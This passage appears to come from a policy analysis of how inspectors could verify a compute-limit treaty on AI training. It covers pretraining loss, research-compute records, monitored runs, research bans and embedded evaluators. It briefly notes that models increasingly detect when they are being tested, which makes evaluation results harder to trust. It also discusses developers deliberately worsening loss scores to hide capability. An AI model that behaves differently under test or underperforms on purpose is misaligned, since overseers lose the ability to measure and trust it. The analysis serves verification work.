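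The Soviet Union also had no practical way to change the rock under Kazakhstan. It could in principle have muffled a small test by detonating it in a huge underground cavity, but the Office of Technology Assessment judged that no method of evasion posed a serious problem above 10 kilotons, far below the 150-kiloton limit. AI developers, by contrast, constantly work to raise K, whether or not there is a treaty.

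The offset for AI therefore grows, unlike the geological one. Once analysts had calibrated a test site with a few good measurements, they could use the same correction for every later explosion there. If K typically triples each year, an analyst who measures it perfectly and then never updates the figure will be off by a factor of about 3 after one year, as large as the error from ignoring Soviet geology altogether, and by a factor of 81 after four years. Inspectors of AI would have to keep measuring K for as long as the treaty lasted.

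## Evidence that would narrow the margin

Inspectors who gather evidence about a rival's methods can lower the upper value of one or more factors in K, and M falls with it. Suppose they find good reason to cut the upper value of the hidden lead from 10 to 3, while the other factors stay as they were. The squared logarithms now add up to 1.455 instead of 2.228, so the combined factor is

10^√1.455 = 10^1.206 = 16,

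and M is 3 × 16 = 48, down from 93.

| Upper values (hidden lead, post-training, data) | M at the 95th percentile | Chance that K exceeds 100 | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 3 | 93 | 4.7% | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3, 10, 3 | 48 | 1.9% | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| 1, 10, 3 | 38 | 1.2% | 2.6 × 10^25 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 20 | 0.1% | 5.0 × 10^25 |

Cutting the pretraining factor to a third only halves M, because post-training is as uncertain as before and now accounts for more than two thirds of the total. Even proof that the rival had no secret pretraining methods would leave M at 38. After the first cut, evidence about post-training helps the analyst more than further evidence about pretraining.

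The smaller margin helps lawful developers because it nearly doubles the trigger while keeping the chance that a run just below it is a violation at 5%. But the 99th-percentile margin is still about 150, and the 95th-percentile margin is about 126 if the factors have a correlation of 0.5. The analyst could not clear the rival using either of these margins.

### Reported pretraining loss

In November 2026, Pachocki proposed that AI developers agree on common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. They would stay within each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's monitoring of models' chains of thought, and then set the next limit. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, posting as Tenobrus, who thinks loss is a much better basis for limits than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration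 in AI research seems to come from compute efficiency.

A treaty analyst could use the same figure to estimate K. If the rival declares its compute and an inspector measures its base model's loss, the analyst can look up how much compute the reference recipe would need to reach that loss. Dividing that by the declared compute gives the rival's K for pretraining, including the effect of any secret methods and data. The loss measurement has to be precise, because on the loss curve used for the central estimate, a loss 0.02 lower corresponds to about three times as much effective compute. To estimate the hidden lead to within a factor of 3, inspectors would need to measure loss to within about 1%.

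The published figures are far less comparable than that, because OpenAI and Anthropic use different private texts and different tokenizers. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token and would make its models look closer to any fixed limit than OpenAI's. For example, if one model splits a 4,000-byte text into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, and another splits it into 1,250 tokens with an average loss of 0.72, the second looks much better. But both have a total loss of 900, so they predict the text equally well.

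The repair is to divide the total by something that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, such as the number of bytes:

bits per byte = (loss per token × number of tokens) / (number of bytes × ln 2).

Both models then score 0.325. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* notes that the llama.cpp project, which makes software for running language models, has explored this approach, and that researchers have long used a per-character version.

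Inspectors would also need a shared text to test models on. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026) think a reasonable third party could assemble one fairly easily. Ivanov has already done something similar for 19 open reasoning models, testing their base models on web text, code and other material newer than their training data. The main result barely changed with the mix of text. That eases a worry about OpenAI's record, which uses only code, although losses on individual datasets agreed less closely.

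Several people at OpenAI replied to Davidmanheim that they hadn't meant the proposal as a finished rule and that adjusting for tokenizers wasn't hard. They seem to be right about the adjustment. Mowshowitz thinks how loss changes across one developer's family of models is informative even without a shared text. It would be more informative under a treaty, because the developer would also declare the compute for each run, and the analyst could see when loss fell further than the extra compute could explain.

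Gaming is a more serious problem. A rival under a treaty wants a worse score, because a high loss makes its K look low, whereas benchmark organisers usually worry about developers training on the test to get a better one. A model's loss rises sharply when it treats text in the test as nearly impossible, even if that does no harm in practice, so a very capable model can have a terrible loss. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's argument that making loss look worse does a developer almost no commercial harm, since customers don't buy pretraining loss. To lower a score for general capability, a developer would have to make its product worse or lie, and auditors could catch the lie more easily.

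Larsen and colleagues propose that technical auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out any ability the developer had hidden. They expect auditors to notice flagrant gaming, but admit that it may be unclear what counts as gaming when a developer changes its tokenizer or training objective for ordinary reasons. Without such auditors, a reported loss gives only a lower bound on the rival's pretraining K, so the analyst may raise M if the loss is surprisingly low but shouldn't reduce it if the loss is high.

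Loss also doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds, as Kaplan showed with pairs of models that had equal loss but very different scores. Among Ivanov's open models, capability at a fixed loss rose by 6.9 points a year on the Epoch index. At the LLaMA slope, that equals the gain from multiplying training compute by between five and six each year, though some of it comes from models using more compute when they answer. A trustworthy loss figure would move the analyst from the first row of the table above to the second, but never to the last. A limit on loss might even raise the true post-training factor, if developers shift their effort to reinforcement learning as Kaplan expects.

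Efficiency gains can also accumulate while a limit holds. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman objected that developers would keep finding better algorithms during a pause, and that a rival who stole them could suddenly end it. Lorica reports a similar objection from Anthropic. If methods improved tenfold a year, a developer could gain a hidden tenfold lead in one year without training any model that revealed it. That would cancel everything the analyst gained by cutting the factor to 3.

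Larsen and colleagues reply that almost every way of slowing AI leaves some backlog of this kind. They think the backlog does net harm only if the later burst of progress outweighs the time gained, and that developers might lift the limits gradually or never. They support a loss limit, but would support it much more strongly if it came with measures against unused algorithmic progress. Their reply is reasonable for a proposal meant to buy time, but it doesn't help an analyst who has to say what the rival's next run could produce.

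### Declarations of research compute

Stein-Perlman would rather cap compute than loss, and thinks it is crucial to limit AI research as well as training runs. A treaty could at least require developers to declare the compute they use for research. The declared 10^25 FLOP run may be a small part of the compute a rival used that year. Ten thousand H100 chips at 50% utilisation can perform about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, so the run would use only 6% of that. If the rival must also account for the other 94%, inspectors can look for experiments, synthetic data generation and training runs that the rival did not declare.

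This evidence bears mainly on the hidden lead. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that researchers need larger runs to learn which ideas are worth using. If the records show no experiment above 10^23 FLOP, the rival hasn't tested its methods at even a hundredth of the size of its declared run, so it would be taking a risk with any method whose benefit appears only at scale.

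But a rival can take that risk and get lucky. Its early experiments may need only eight H100s, and Scher knows of no way to reliably find every cluster of that size. A rival can also steal a better method, or hire someone who already knows one, without using any research compute. If the records look honest, an analyst might lower the upper value of 10 a little, but could hardly justify lowering it to 3.

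Records are more useful for checking other evidence. Scher suggests that inspectors could ask for meeting notes, code changes and logs of what the chips were doing, or require a cryptographically signed record of the developer's code for later audit. The Chemical Weapons Convention already requires states to declare relevant activities and open facility records to inspectors. A developer might accept record checks more readily than permanent inspectors, but Scher considers them weaker evidence.

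### Watching medium-sized runs

Inspectors could measure K directly if they watched a run from start to finish. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let them do so for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. It would prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips in those facilities. Inspectors would monitor these runs to prevent forbidden training, but they would also learn how efficient a developer is.

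The inspectors could train the reference recipe with 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP as a baseline. At the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's price estimate, the three runs together would cost a little over a million dollars. Comparing the rival's models with these would give K at each size, and the trend would give some warning of methods whose advantage grows with scale. For example, if K rose from 2 at 10^22 FLOP to 4 at 10^24, the same trend would put it at about 5.7 at 10^25.

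A monitored run could remove more of the margin than reported loss could, because it can include post-training and the rival's own data. In the best case, the analyst could cut each of the two largest factors to 3 and use an M of 20. At the 99th percentile, M would be about 44, so the rival would pass that stricter test too.

The best case assumes that the rival uses its best methods while inspectors are watching, but it has a strong incentive to hold them back. A treaty could address this by limiting larger runs to methods that the developer has already shown in a monitored run. The rival could still keep a better method secret, but using it in the 10^25 FLOP run would break a second rule that inspectors can check. Scher recommends a similar check, in which inspectors or their software review the code used for training on monitored chips and look for new methods. A group that had developed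 a new method in a small secret data centre would want large clusters to make full use of it, and the largest clusters are the hardest to hide.

Extrapolation remains a weakness, because testing at the inspectors' three sizes wouldn't reveal a method that helps only above 10^24 FLOP. The review also doesn't cover a data centre that inspectors don't know about.

### Restricting research and approving methods

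A ban on research into better training methods, backed by a list of permitted methods, is the only measure here that would limit both the typical K and the hidden lead. If the ban worked perfectly from the first day, a typical developer's K would stay at 1, and the 95th-percentile margin would stay at 31 instead of reaching 840 after three years.

Scher's informal, speculative estimate is that making such research illegal would cut effort on it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most people and companies obey the law and investors would leave. If progress slowed in proportion, a threefold yearly gain would shrink to 12% at most, and the margin after three years would be between 32 and 43. However, the remaining effort might include a well-funded state project, in which case the analyst could not treat the rival as a typical developer.

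Verification is the hard part, and Scher lists 28 mechanisms that might help: eight against covert projects, twelve for organisations that declare themselves, five for monitoring chips, and three for keeping dangerous knowledge and models from spreading. Whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would probably be the best ways to find a covert project, and both already exist. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, pays people who report financial crimes 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher estimates that there are thousands or tens of thousands of researchers who matter, few enough for governments to give attention to most of them.

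For declared organisations, Scher prefers automated checks. An AI system could read a company's code and report only whether the code breaks the rules, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors would have to be sure that the check ran every time and that nobody could fool it.

Checking code against a list of approved methods is easier than doing the same for data, which may be the larger source of progress. A developer might improve its data just by choosing better text, and the techniques for proving which data went into a model aren't ready for use. Scher suggests cruder rules, such as limiting how much AI-generated text a developer may use or which subjects the data may cover.

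According to Scher, secret data centres are the greatest difficulty, and the difficulty grows as AI systems take over research. Relying on human experts makes a covert project harder to staff and hide, because experts are scarce, they talk, and some of them report crimes. Once AI can do most of the work, the project needs only chips and a capable model. Inspectors could check what AI systems are working on, but only on chips they know about. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a model for inspecting suspected sites. It lets members demand an inspection of any facility at short notice, with no right of refusal, though no member has ever done so.

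Scher is uncertain how easily countries could verify such restrictions, and warns that a government could misuse some of the mechanisms for surveillance or political repression. In the running example, assuming that research had stopped would be rash. An analyst who trusts the restrictions could assume that the typical K grows more slowly but keep the hidden lead at 10, because the ban on public research does little to limit a rival that ignores it.

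### Evaluators inside the laboratory

After the first cut in the table, most of the remaining uncertainty comes from post-training, and inspectors can reduce it only by examining finished models. An outsider who tests only a developer's public products may miss its strongest model. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's strongest internal model in November 2026 scored 186.3 on the company's version of the Epoch index, 6.9 points above Claude Fable 5.2, its best released model. At the LLaMA slope, that difference corresponds to almost six times as much training compute.

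OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the company with access similar to an employee's and test models before release. Governments have similarly placed inspectors in nuclear plants for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, has kept full-time resident inspectors at every American plant since 1978.

A capability test covers every factor at once, because it measures what the rival's model can do, whether that comes from secret algorithms, better data or more reinforcement learning. Suppose the tests show a model equal to what the reference recipe gets from 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The analyst still has to allow for ability that the tests missed or the developer could add later. If there is a 5% chance that this extra ability is equivalent to multiplying compute by more than 5, about the gap between OpenAI's o1 and o3, then M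 is 15. The factor of 5 is an illustration, but even a factor of 30 would leave the rival within the limit.

Tests tend to underestimate what a model can do, which is the dangerous direction for an error. Passing a test shows that a model can do something, but failing may only mean that the evaluator didn't find the right way to ask. Scher notes that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, which makes their results harder to trust, and that nobody can yet put an upper bound on a model's capabilities. Scher therefore treats an unexpectedly high score as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a violation, and an unexpectedly low score should be treated just as cautiously.

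Resident evaluators can partly make up for this by talking to researchers, reading internal results and comparing several models over time. They could also notice a method that the company had found but not yet used, which no test of a finished model would reveal. But they see only the organisations that let them in, and METR's work at Anthropic showed that a company may redact the efficiency estimates an outside analyst needs. A treaty would have to give inspectors the right to report K, or at least whether it exceeds an agreed figure, without publishing the methods behind it.

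### Trying to beat the margin

An inspecting government can also give its own researchers 10^25 FLOP and ask them to build the most capable model they can. If they achieve a K of 60, an M of 48 is hard to justify for a rival with similar talent. The final run would cost perhaps ten million dollars, on top of the cost of the research. The experiment would test all the factors together at the relevant scale, so analysts would no longer have to guess whether the separate gains overlap.

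A low result is much less informative. If the team reaches only a K of 5, the rival may still know something the team doesn't. Each of the first 76 records in the NanoGPT speedrun was later beaten, often within weeks. The trial therefore gives only a lower bound on the largest possible K, so by itself it can justify raising M but not lowering it.

Repeating the trial with 19 independent teams would supply the sample that a 95% bound needs, at a cost of about $190 million in final runs. The bound would apply only to another team drawn from the same pool, and the rival isn't one. It may have worked on the problem for longer, with more people and with help from stronger AI systems, and the inspecting side can't learn from its own experiments whether it has.

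The trial also puts the treaty at risk. A team that succeeded would have built a model near or beyond the forbidden capability and would know how to do it again. If its methods leaked, the typical K would rise everywhere. The government running the trial would have to protect those methods as carefully as it hopes other governments protect theirs. It would probably also want inspectors from the other side present, because the project would look exactly like an attempt to cheat to anyone outside it.
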